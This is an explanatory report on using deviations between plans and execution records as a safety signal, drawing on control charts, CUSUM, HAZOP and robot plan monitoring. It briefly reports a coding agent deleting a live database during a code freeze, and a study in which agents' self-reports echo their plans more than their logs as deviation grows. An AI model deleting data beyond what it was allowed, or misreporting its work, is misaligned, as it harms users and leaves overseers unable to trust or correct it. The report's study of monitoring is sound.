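# Measuring the gap between planned and executed actions in autonomous systems as a safety signal

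## What is compared when a plan is checked against its execution

Many machines and programs carry out tasks without a person directing each step. They usually follow a plan, a description of the task fixed before the system acts, such as a list of steps for a factory controller, a route for a drone, or a paragraph of text for a language-model agent (a program in which a model trained on text chooses actions and carries them out on a computer). The logs and sensor readings left afterwards form an execution record. A deviation is any difference between the plan and the execution record, harmful or not. Engineers have treated deviations as a warning of trouble for about a century.

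Deviations from a plan are attractive as a safety signal because detecting them takes little knowledge. A monitor with no model of chemistry can still flag a valve opening that is not in the plan. If the plan is an approved plan, meaning that a person has accepted it, a deviation also departs from what that person permitted. The difficulty is in deciding what to compare with what, and then judging what a difference means.

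### The tank-filling example

An autonomous controller must fill a tank. Its approved plan has four steps: open the inlet valve (O), start the pump (P), stop the pump when the liquid reaches 0.80 m (S), and close the valve (C). The execution record shows that the controller opened the valve (O), started the pump (P), opened the drain (D), and stopped the pump at 0.86 m (S), but never closed the valve (C).

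The record therefore contains an added step (D), a wrong value (0.86 m instead of 0.80 m) and an omitted step (C). The table shows how each of these deviations, and some others, would look if it occurred alone.

| Deviation | What the record would read |
|---|---|
| None | O, P, S at 0.80 m, C |
| Added step | O, P, D, S at 0.80 m, C |
| Omitted step | O, P, S at 0.80 m |
| Wrong value | O, P, S at 0.86 m, C |
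| Reordering | P, O, S at 0.80 m, C (the pump starts against a closed valve) |
| Repetition | O, P, P, S at 0.80 m, C |
| Lateness | O, P, S at 0.80 m, then C an hour after it was due |

Lateness is visible only if the plan gives times. The four-step plan gives none, so a monitor with no other information cannot flag C as late, however long it waits. But S at 0.86 m is a kind of lateness, because if the level was rising by 0.02 m a minute, the pump ran three minutes too long.

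Lists of this sort are common in the study of procedures. In hazard studies, process engineers work through a list of guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Graders for *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents understand everyday procedures, look for missing, unnecessary and repeated steps. The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, expected omissions to be the most frequent human error, because a person can lose a step while forming the plan, holding it in memory or carrying it out, and can then fail to notice the omission when checking progress.

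Even the number of deviations depends on how the record is matched to the plan. The tank record can be read as the plan with D added and C left out, or as the plan with D in place of S and S in place of C. Both readings change two steps. Most people would prefer the reading that keeps S matched to S. Researchers who compare event logs with prescribed processes make this choice systematically using alignments, which are the step-by-step matchings of a log to a permitted run that have the lowest total penalty for mismatches.

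### Commands, effects and purposes

The question "Did the system do what was planned?" conflates three comparisons: the plan with the commands the system issued, those commands with their physical or digital effects, and those effects with what people wanted.

The clearest case is a gap between the plan and the commands. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should be changing anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The agent should not have issued the deletion command, but nothing suggests that the command itself malfunctioned.

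On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should have when the pressure rose, but failed to close when the pressure fell. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had been sent, not that the valve had closed. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the staff did not know that coolant was escaping and cut back the flow of emergency cooling water. This helped to uncover the core, which partly melted. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and says a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute.

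Software can also issue a command that doesn't take effect. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes a user's account of such a failure in Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, from the same month as the Replit case. A command to create a folder failed, the tool allegedly continued as if the folder existed, and the move commands that followed overwrote all but one of the files. A check that compared only the commands with the plan might have found no mismatch.

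A monitor's role is less clear when a system carries out its commands and the result is still wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit them. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic. The car did so, pulling the pedestrian forward. Pulling over was a designed response, and the steering and brakes were not at fault, but people wanted the car to stay where it was in that situation.

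In the tank example, each gap can occur without the others. The controller might depart from the plan by opening the drain for two seconds, which helpfully flushes out some sediment. It might issue O, P, S and C in the correct order, but the inlet valve jams half shut at the end, with no consequence because a second valve upstream holds. Or every step might succeed and bring the level to exactly 0.80 m when someone needed the tank empty. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, accordingly asks engineers to look for deviations in every part of a system: sensing, understanding, deciding, acting and the underlying infrastructure.

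The gap a record shows depends on what was recorded. If the entry "S at 0.86 m" marks when the command was given, the controller gave it late. If the entry marks when the pump stopped, the controller may have given the command on time and the pump may have been slow to respond.

The record can also be false. On the night of 10 to 11 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot north of London was filling with petrol. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), the British regulators' account of the causes, the level display stopped rising at 03:05 although the tank went on filling, so its three alarms, all set at higher levels, could not operate. An independent switch that should have shut off the flow was inoperable. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof, and the explosion that followed injured over 40 people. Comparing the displayed level with a planned stopping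 level would have revealed nothing wrong, but comparing it with the level implied by the inflow would have shown a growing gap.

The reports that language-model agents write on their own work are another doubtful record of execution. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans, action logs and final reports from 5,851 coding sessions. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. A monitor that uses such reports as its execution record will therefore tend to understate deviation when the deviation is largest.

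### References, residuals and thresholds

A reference is whatever a record is compared with, and the choice of reference can determine the verdict. If the reference is the approved plan, opening the drain (D) is a deviation. If it is normal behaviour, D may not be a deviation, provided every fill last month included a short flush. A third possible reference is the authorised scope, which is the set of actions the operator has permitted, whether or not a plan lists them. Under that reference, D is acceptable if the controller has permission to use the drain.

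A model's prediction can also serve as the reference, and the residual is then the measured value minus the predicted one. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), treats a residual as an indicator of a fault. The simplest model of the tank job assumes that the controller works as planned, so it predicts a level of 0.80 m when the pump stops. The residual is 0.86 − 0.80 = +0.06 m. A richer model would predict the level at every moment. If the pump alone raises the level by 0.04 m a minute and the open drain removes half of that, then five minutes after D the model predicts a rise of 0.20 m, the sensor shows a rise of 0.10 m, and the residual is −0.10 m. This residual would reveal the open drain even if the log had no entry for it.

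Sensors are noisy, so residuals are almost never zero, and a monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through. For example, suppose that residuals at the stop follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, centred on zero in harmless fills and on +0.06 m in harmful ones. For the last column of the table, suppose also that one fill in 1,000 is harmful.

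| Alarm if the residual exceeds | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 31% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.03 m | 6.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.05 m | 0.6% | 31% | 10% |
| 0.07 m | 0.02% | 69% | 57% |

Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful fills but also flags more of the harmless ones, because the two curves overlap. No threshold removes both errors, so removing them requires better evidence, for instance from a steadier sensor or a test such as CUSUM that adds up small deviations over time.

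The last column follows from Bayes' theorem. With p for the share of cases that are harmful, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

When p is very small, the harmless cases are so numerous that even a small f produces far more false alarms than real ones. At the 0.03 m threshold, 100,000 fills include 100 harmful ones, of which the monitor flags 93, and 99,900 harmless ones, of which it flags about 6,670. The false alarm rate (6.7% here) is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which is nearly 99%.

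Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did the same calculation for computer security. He assumed a small installation with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson did not measure these frequencies, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. He also cited research in power stations and mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

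Serious harms from autonomous systems can be even rarer. Cruise estimated that its faulty collision response could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A monitor for that fault with one false alarm every 100,000 miles would produce 100 to 1,000 false alarms for each such collision.

### How large a deviation is, and whether it matters

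The methods developed since the 1920s are used to determine how large a deviation is and whether it matters. Size is easier to determine. A residual measures it in metres, and plan compliance scores, such as those in *From Plan to Action* (2026), measure it for language-model agents. Whether a deviation matters depends on facts that the comparison does not contain. IFAC defines a fault as an "unpermitted" deviation, so somebody has to decide beforehand what is permitted.

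Current graders of AI agents use different rules to judge departures from a plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for judging agents by their goals, plans and actions, gives its top mark only to plans carried out completely, with an explicit justification for any departure. *StepBench* judges departures by their consequences, and accepts reordered steps that don't change the outcome and extra steps that do no harm. The two rules can disagree in the tank example, because opening a drain with a good explanation might satisfy the first rule but violate the second by ruining the batch.

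A bad plan can also be followed perfectly. Reason distinguishes slips and lapses, in which actions do not go as planned, from mistakes, in which actions go as planned but the plan is inadequate. A monitor that compares actions with a plan can detect slips and lapses but not mistakes. If somebody typed 0.80 m instead of 0.60 m, and the tank has an opening at 0.70 m, the record O, P, S at 0.80 m, C matches the plan even though the tank spilled. Conversely, departing from the plan can be right, as when a surge in the supply makes the level rise rapidly towards the rim and the system opens the drain.

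In the 2,646 coding sessions for which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had both a plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether a developer later changed or removed its code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). Later edits are a weak measure of harm, since a developer may also rewrite safe code, but the result is still evidence against treating a raw deviation score as a measure of danger.

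Some users do complain when an agent departs from an agreed plan. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. Of the 6,623 failures they found, 763 (11.5%) were departures from a plan agreed with the user. People post about what annoys them, so this figure is a share of complaints and doesn't measure how often agents depart from plans. In a follow-up study with 73 experienced users, the kinds of failure participants rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice.

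## Control charts and hazard studies, 1924 to 1974

Factories had to judge the size and importance of deviations long before they had autonomous controllers, and the methods for judging each developed separately. In the 1920s, a physicist in the American telephone industry worked out how large a deviation must be before it is worth investigating. British chemical engineers developed a way in the 1960s to list deviations in advance and judge what each would lead to.

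### Chance causes and assignable causes

Around 1920 Western Electric, which made equipment for the Bell telephone system, found that adjusting a machine after every imperfect result could make its output more variable, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008). In the tank example, suppose that the final level varies by chance around 0.80 m, and that after each fill an operator lowers the stopping level by the amount of any overfill or raises it by the amount of any underfill. The next fill then contains its own chance error plus a correction for an error that would not have recurred. The two errors are independent, so their variances add. The variance of the final level therefore doubles, and its standard deviation rises by 41%.

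Leaving the machine alone is also wrong if something in it has changed. The company asked the physicist Walter Shewhart how to tell the two situations apart. On 16 May 1924 he issued a memorandum with a sketch of a control chart, according to the US standards institute NIST. A control chart shows measurements in time order, with a centre line at their average and a limit on either side.

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, explained the idea behind the limits by asking readers to write the letter *a* several times. The letters differ because of the paper, the pencil and countless other small influences, yet one person's letters stay recognisably different from another's. Shewhart called such unknown influences chance causes. A process subject only to a constant set of chance causes still varies, but within limits that engineers can predict from past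 experience. An assignable cause, such as a worn valve, lies outside that set, and an engineer can find and remove it.

Shewhart put the limits three standard deviations above and below the average, and treated any point outside them as a sign of trouble. For one type of telephone apparatus, about 1.1% of pieces were defective in an average month, and the upper limit was 2.5%. May (3.0%) and October (2.8%) exceeded it, and engineers later found at least some of the causes. For a second type, a month with 2.8% defective was within the limits, because inspectors examined less than a third as many pieces and smaller samples vary more.

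Shewhart insisted that only experience could justify a rule of three standard deviations, because probability theory does not single out the number three. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, he had found that this rule roughly balanced the cost of searching for nonexistent causes against the cost of missing real ones.

The book describes some of that experience. Between 1923–24 and 1926, as engineers removed assignable causes from the production of about 30 telephone items, the average share of defective pieces fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. There was no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed. A test of a new insulating material is more informative, although it is a single case. Several points in a series of 204 measurements fell outside the limits, and researchers found and removed several causes. A new series stayed within the limits, and considerable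 further work revealed no more causes, so in this case the limits correctly indicated both when there were causes to find and when there were none.

### Adding up small deviations

A chart with three-standard-deviation limits is slow to reveal small, lasting changes. Suppose a steadier sensor reduces the standard deviation of the tank's final-level residuals from 2 cm to 1 cm. The controller fills the tank ten times a day and records one reading per fill. Then the inlet valve starts to leak, letting in liquid after the pump stops and shifting the average residual from 0 to +1 cm.

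A monitor's speed is usually measured by its average run length, the mean number of readings up to an alarm. This should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a change. If each reading independently has the same chance p of causing an alarm, the average run length is 1/p. When readings follow a bell curve and the only limit is an upper one at +3 cm, p is 0.00135 if nothing has changed, as Kao noted in *Comparison of Several Procedures for Process Control* (1965). That gives a false alarm every 741 readings on average, or every 74 days. With the leak, the limit is only two standard deviations above the new average, so p rises to 0.0228 and the average run length falls to 44 readings. The leak therefore goes undetected for more than four days on average, and for more than ten days in one case out of ten.

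The chart is slow because it tests each reading separately. Twenty slightly high readings in a row cause no alarm, although they would be very unlikely in a sound tank. In 1941 Shewhart recommended looking for runs as well, such as seven consecutive points on the same side of the centre line. The leak would produce a run of seven high readings after about 15 readings on average. But such a run also occurs by chance in a sound tank about once every 254 readings, so using this rule in place of the 3 cm limit roughly triples the number of false alarms.

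In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a better way to use past readings, the cumulative sum test or CUSUM. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. After reading number k, with residual r(k), the new total is

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − b),

and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The constant b is the allowance, the amount that the test subtracts from every residual. In a sound tank the residuals average zero, so the subtraction keeps pulling S down, and the maximum stops it from going below zero. Without that stop, a long good period would build up a large negative total, and a later fault would have to cancel it before it could cause an alarm.

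For the tank, let b be 0.5 cm and the threshold 5 cm. Nine readings after the start of the leak might look like this:

| Fill | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual r (cm) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Total S (cm) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

No reading comes near the 3 cm limit, but the total, S, passes 5 cm at the ninth fill. With the leak, S rises by an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 cm per reading, so it typically takes about ten readings to reach 5 cm.

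Published tables confirm the estimate. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, lists an average run length of 10.38 readings for a one-sided CUSUM with these settings and a shift of one standard deviation. With no shift, it lists 930.89 readings, which for the tank means a false alarm about every 93 days. JMP's *Using ARL to determine the performance of a control chart*, from another software maker, lists average run lengths for the same shift of 43.96 readings for the control chart and 10.4 for the CUSUM. Its charts detect shifts in both directions, which barely changes the delay but halves the average time between false alarms, to 370 readings for the control chart and 465 for the CUSUM.

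The next table gives the average run lengths of the one-sided tests for other shifts. The control chart figures are 1/p, and the CUSUM figures come from SAS.

| Shift in the average level | Control chart, limit 3 cm | CUSUM, b = 0.5 cm, threshold 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 741 | 931 |
| 0.5 cm | 161 | 38 |
| 1 cm | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 cm | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 cm | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is faster for small shifts even though it also raises fewer false alarms. When the control chart's limit is moved to 3.07 cm, so that both tests raise a false alarm every 931 readings, the chart needs about 52 readings to detect the 1 cm leak. Kao similarly compared two-sided tests with a false alarm every 1,100 readings, and reported 84 readings for the control chart and 13 for the CUSUM. For shifts above about 2.5 standard deviations, the control chart is as fast or faster, because a single reading is usually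 enough.

The allowance sets the size of shift that the test is best at finding. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, recommends half the shift one wants to catch. The reason is a comparison of two hypotheses. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the ratio between a reading's probability density with a shift δ and its density without one is

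δr − δ²/2 = δ(r − δ/2).

A reading is therefore evidence for the shift if it is above δ/2 and against it if it is below. With b = δ/2, S is a running total of that evidence, reset to zero whenever it would become negative. According to Bourazas, no other test with the same false alarm interval finds a shift of exactly δ in fewer readings on average.

A smaller allowance makes the test more sensitive but more prone to false alarms. At a threshold of 4, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.25 shortens the delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 8.4 readings to 6.1, but it also shortens the false alarm interval from 335 readings to 77. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) applied the test to squared residuals, which are never negative, and warned that if b is too small, S climbs to any threshold even without a fault. Raising the threshold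 is often worthwhile. With b at 0.5, going from 5 to 6 adds two readings to the delay but lengthens the false alarm interval from 931 readings to 2,553.

These figures assume independent readings that follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, and a fault that does not adapt to the test the way an attacker might. If warm afternoons made several fills in a row read high, the CUSUM would add up the effect of the weather just as it would the effect of a leak.

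Neither test accounts for harm. The average run length for a 1 cm leak is the same whether the tank holds rainwater or petrol, and whether its rim is 1 cm or 1 m above the planned level. The limits depend on how much the process usually varies, so trivial changes can trigger alarms in a very steady process, and a very erratic process can come close to disaster without triggering one.

### Guidewords and consequences

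Chemical engineers tried to anticipate deviations at the design stage. In the early 1960s, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people at the British chemical company ICI met three days a week for four months to examine the design of a new phenol plant. They looked for ways the process could deviate from its design, and for the consequences. ICI refined the method into the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, and applied it to all its processes.

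People outside ICI learned of HAZOP in the 1970s. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* dates the first publication, by Lawley, to 1974 and the first application guide, by two ICI engineers, to 1976. *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia 1976 to 1996* recounts that an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people on 1 June 1974. The first HAZOP course outside ICI took place soon afterwards and was fully booked.

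A HAZOP team goes through a plant part by part, or through a procedure step by step. For each part or step, it states the design intent (what should happen there) and combines it with a list of guidewords. The basic ones are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Engineers later added "early" and "late" for clock time, and "before" and "after" for the order of steps. For every combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and which safeguard would prevent or limit the harm. If the safeguard is missing or too weak, the team recommends a change.

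Suppose the tank will hold a flammable solvent and has an opening at 0.90 m. The table applies each guideword to a step of the plan, with the most serious consequence first.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Filling starts (O, P) ten minutes early, with a cleaner still in the tank | Wrong time in the schedule | Death or injury | Padlock on the power switch during cleaning |
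| No | The pump does not stop (S) | Stuck level sensor | Overflow, possibly fire | Independent high-level switch that cuts the power |
| Other than | Another valve opens instead of the inlet valve (O) | Crossed wiring | A different chemical enters and may react | Position sensor on each valve |
| As well as | The drain opens (D) as well as the pump starting (P) | Software error | Solvent escapes through the drain | Interlock that holds the drain shut while the pump runs |
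| More | The pump stops (S) at 0.86 m | Sensor reads low | Only 4 cm remain below the opening | Alarm from a second sensor |
| Part of | The valve closes only partly (C) | Dirt in the valve | The level creeps up | CUSUM on the final level |
| Before | The pump starts (P) before the valve opens (O) | Commands in the wrong order | The pump overheats and its seal may leak | Interlock between valve and pump |
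| Reverse | Liquid flows back after the pump stops (S) | Loss of supply pressure | Contaminated supply | Non-return valve |
| After | The valve closes (C) after the next job has begun to empty the tank | Slow valve motor | Too much solvent in the next batch | Outlet lock until the valve has closed |
| Less | The pump stops (S) at 0.74 m | Sensor reads high | The tank needs topping up | Comparison with a flow meter |
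| Late | The valve opens (O) ten minutes late | Controller busy elsewhere | The job ends ten minutes late | None needed |

A control chart could not produce this order. Levels of 0.86 m and 0.74 m are both six standard deviations from the plan, but the first brings the solvent close to the opening and the second causes some delay. Starting ten minutes early and starting ten minutes late are at opposite ends of the table. The open drain might not show on a chart of final levels, because the pump would run until the liquid reached 0.80 m.

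The order depends on what the team knows about the site. If nobody enters the tank, an early start is harmless. A team can also write "none needed" beside a deviation, which justifies having a monitor ignore it.

Engineers can use the results of a HAZOP to decide what a monitor should check. Guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes a quarry where driverless haulers carry material along set paths. Engineers used HAZOP to find possible deviations, then wrote conditions that software could check during operation. One condition is that a hauler can travel safely at 20 km/h if its obstacle detection, braking, steering, path and speed show no deviation and no obstacle or curve is within 10 m. Another, for loading and unloading, allows at most 50 milliseconds for messages between the vehicle and its surroundings and 100 milliseconds for the onboard system to act on a command. When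 a delay broke the second condition, the engineers increased the time for slowing down and stopping. The project shows that a hazard study can be turned into a monitor, but because the engineers worked with simulated machines, it does not show how many real faults the monitor would catch.

### What a hazard study can miss

HAZOP has no equivalent of the run-length tables. SCI describes it as a qualitative technique that depends on the team's intuition and judgement. Calculating the share of hazards a team misses would require a complete list of the plant's hazards, which is what the study is meant to produce.

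Some omissions are still predictable. Teams usually consider deviations one at a time because the number of combinations grows quickly. For example, four steps and eleven guidewords give 44 prompts but 946 pairs. At Buncefield, the level display stuck while the independent switch was inoperable. A team that considered only the stuck display could have accepted the switch as an adequate safeguard, as in the second row of the table.

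The guidewords also describe departures from the design intent, so a team, like a monitor, can miss a wrong number in the plan unless somebody questions that number. A study covers only the design the team reviews. The official inquiry into Flixborough traced the explosion to a temporary pipe that staff had installed to bypass a reactor they had removed because it was cracked. A study of the original plant would not have included that pipe.

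## Robots that check their own plans, 1971 to 2007

A HAZOP team judges deviations before the plant runs, but a mobile robot meets deviations that nobody has listed and must decide which of them matter while it works. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California worked on this problem with a robot nicknamed Shakey. *Shakey the Robot* dates the project from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a battery-powered vehicle with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A computer controlled it by radio as it moved among seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes.

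Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must monitor whether its plan is succeeding. This is execution monitoring, in which the robot checks as it acts whether the world meets the conditions for the rest of the plan.

### Preconditions, effects and kernels

Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, described each action with three lists of facts. The preconditions must be true before the action, the additions become true because of it, and the deletions stop being true. For example, going through a door from room 1 to room 2 requires the robot to be in room 1, deletes that fact, and adds the fact that the robot is in room 2. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would lead from the current facts to the goal.

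The tank-filling plan can take the same form. Its goal is a level of 0.80 ± 0.02 m, with the pump off and both the inlet valve and the drain closed.

| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| O: open the valve | None | Valve open | Valve closed |
| P: start the pump | Valve open | Pump running | Pump off |
| S: let the level reach 0.80 m, then stop the pump | Level below 0.80 m, drain shut, valve open, pump running | Level at 0.80 m, pump off | Level below 0.80 m, pump running |
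| C: close the valve | Pump off | Valve closed | Valve open |

Another program, PLANEX, supervised the execution. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explained how it found a kernel for each remaining part of the plan, meaning the facts that must hold for that part to work. PLANEX computed the kernels backwards from the goal. The last kernel is the goal itself. The kernel before any earlier point in the plan is

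K(i) = preconditions of step i + the facts in K(i+1) that step i does not add.

For example, C adds "valve closed", so that fact is in kernel 5 but not in kernel 4.

| Kernel | Facts that must be true | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Level at 0.80 m, drain shut, pump off, valve closed | None (job done) |
| 4 | Level at 0.80 m, drain shut, pump off | C |
| 3 | Level below 0.80 m, drain shut, valve open, pump running | S |
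| 2 | Level below 0.80 m, drain shut, valve open | P |
| 1 | Level below 0.80 m, drain shut | O |

Before every action, PLANEX checked the kernels from the highest number to the lowest and carried out the step belonging to the first true one. If none was true, it called STRIPS to make a new plan.

Many facts occur in several kernels, and testing a fact took a lot of computing time, so PLANEX stored the plan in a triangle table. Each cell holds the facts that its column supplies and its row needs. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes the table in detail.

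| Needed by | True at the start | Added by O | Added by P | Added by S | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | | | | | |
| P | | Valve open | | | |
| S | Level below 0.80 m, drain shut | Valve open | Pump running | | |
| C | | | | Pump off | |
| Goal | Drain shut | | | Level at 0.80 m, pump off | Valve closed |

Every kernel is a rectangle that includes the bottom left cell. Kernel 3, for example, covers the rows from S down to the goal and the columns from the start to P. A single false fact rules out every kernel that contains it, so an open drain rules out all five.

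### Which deviations need a response

If the valve is still open from an earlier job when the controller begins, kernels 5, 4 and 3 are false but kernel 2 is true, so the controller skips O and starts the pump. If somebody then closes the valve during filling, only kernel 1 is true, and the controller repeats O. Kernel 3 is then true again because the pump never stopped, so the controller continues with S without repeating P. If a lamp fails in the next room, the controller does not react, because no kernel includes the lamp's state.

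Checking the kernels would reveal the opened drain, the level of 0.86 m and the valve left open in the record from the start of this report. The open drain makes every kernel false. When no kernel was true, Fikes had STRIPS treat each one as a possible goal, so that a short repair could bring the robot back to the original plan. Here the repair is to shut the drain, which makes kernel 3 true. A level of 0.86 m also makes every kernel false, because it is neither below 0.80 m nor close enough to it, so the controller needs another repair. If the level is correct but the valve is still open, kernel 4 is true and the controller must still carry out C to finish the job.

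Fikes illustrated the method with a task of pushing three boxes together. The robot's model has one box in the wrong place, omits another box and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box and repeats the interrupted step. It then finds that two of the three boxes are already together and skips the push to join them. At the closed door no kernel is true, so STRIPS plans a five-step detour through two other doors, after which the robot returns to the last step of the original plan.

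These choices rest on a guarantee that if a kernel is true and the actions have the effects in their descriptions, the robot can carry out the remaining steps and they will achieve the goal. The robot therefore needs to respond to a deviation only if it affects a condition that the rest of the plan needs. In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) proved a general version of this guarantee for any planning language that supports regression, which means working out what must be true before an action for a given fact to be true after it. Under their version of the PLANEX rule, the robot carries out a step exactly when the plan from that step onwards still works and no shorter remainder of the plan would.

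Ignoring irrelevant deviations saved time. Fikes and colleagues considered replanning after every step too slow, since their planner took 3 to 14 minutes on each test problem. But they did not report how often PLANEX caught real failures, and the three-box example is a scenario Fikes anticipated, not a log of a run, so the case for kernels depended on the proof.

The proof also assumes that the robot can tell which facts are true. Later planning systems often made the same assumption. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) described a monitor that received new information as ready-made logical statements, but did not explain how a robot would get them from its sensors. PLANEX also could not explain failures. If the tank's inlet valve were jammed shut, kernel 1 would stay true and the controller would repeat O indefinitely.

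### Commanded and observed states on Deep Space 1

NASA's Remote Agent addressed both problems. It controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of a week in May 1999, and consisted of a planner, an executive that turned plans into commands, and a diagnostic program called Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explained how the diagnosis worked.

Livingstone modeled each component as a short list of modes. A power switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on, stuck off, or tripped and in need of resetting. When the executive sent a command, Livingstone predicted the next mode of each component and the sensor readings that should follow. The predictions were qualitative, such as "current is zero", unlike the numerical residuals that engineers compute from physical models. If the readings differed from the prediction, Livingstone searched for the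 most likely combination of modes that would explain them. If the executive switched off the camera but both the switch sensor and the current sensor still showed that it was on, a stuck switch would explain both readings. If only the switch sensor showed "on", a faulty sensor would be more likely.

Every component also had an "unknown" mode, which was consistent with any reading, except for a few components that the engineers considered very unlikely to fail. Livingstone could therefore infer that a part had failed in a way nobody had described, but could not identify how. For known failures it recommended a repair, such as sending the command again. If repairs kept failing, the executive put the spacecraft in a safe standby state and requested a new plan, which took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

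The engineers could not rely on a real failure occurring during the experiment, so they simulated failures by feeding Remote Agent false readings. In a run that began on 17 May, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on, as intended. In a shorter run on 21 May, it correctly diagnosed a failed sensor rather than a fault in the device that the sensor was measuring, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission. Remote Agent also detected a thruster that was stuck off and switched to a different set of thrusters.

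*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) also describes two real problems. On the morning of 18 May, people on the ground noticed that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The same timing error could have happened thousands of times in ground tests but never did. The team ended the run after achieving about 70% of the experiment's objectives. On 21 May, other software on the spacecraft failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence, and its record of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. This was harmless, and the run achieved the remaining objectives.

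The flight showed that a spacecraft could diagnose faults on board, but the model already described the injected faults. The real problems were in software that the model did not cover. Livingstone predicted states from the commands it observed, so when the executive failed to send a command, the engine kept running as predicted. People found the error by comparing the commands with the plan, the simpler of the two comparisons, and it helped that they were outside the stalled system.

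### What an agent can expect

PLANEX and Livingstone each compared the world with a different reference. Researchers in goal-driven autonomy, who build agents that can choose new goals when something unexpected happens, call such references "expectations" and have compared several kinds.

- Immediate expectations are the preconditions of the next action.
- State expectations are all the facts that the model predicts at this point.
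- Informed expectations are the accumulated effects of the actions so far.
- Regression expectations are the conditions that the rest of the plan and the goal still need, like PLANEX's kernels.
- "Goldilocks" expectations combine informed and regression expectations.

To see how they differ, suppose the tank controller has opened the valve (O) and is about to start the pump (P). Its model also covers a lamp in the next room and the controller's battery charge. The table shows which expectations would reveal each of three surprises.

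| Expectation | The drain has opened | The lamp has failed | O used twice the predicted charge, but enough is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | No | No | No |
| State | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informed | No | No | Yes |
| Regression | Yes | No | No |
| Goldilocks | Yes | No | Yes |

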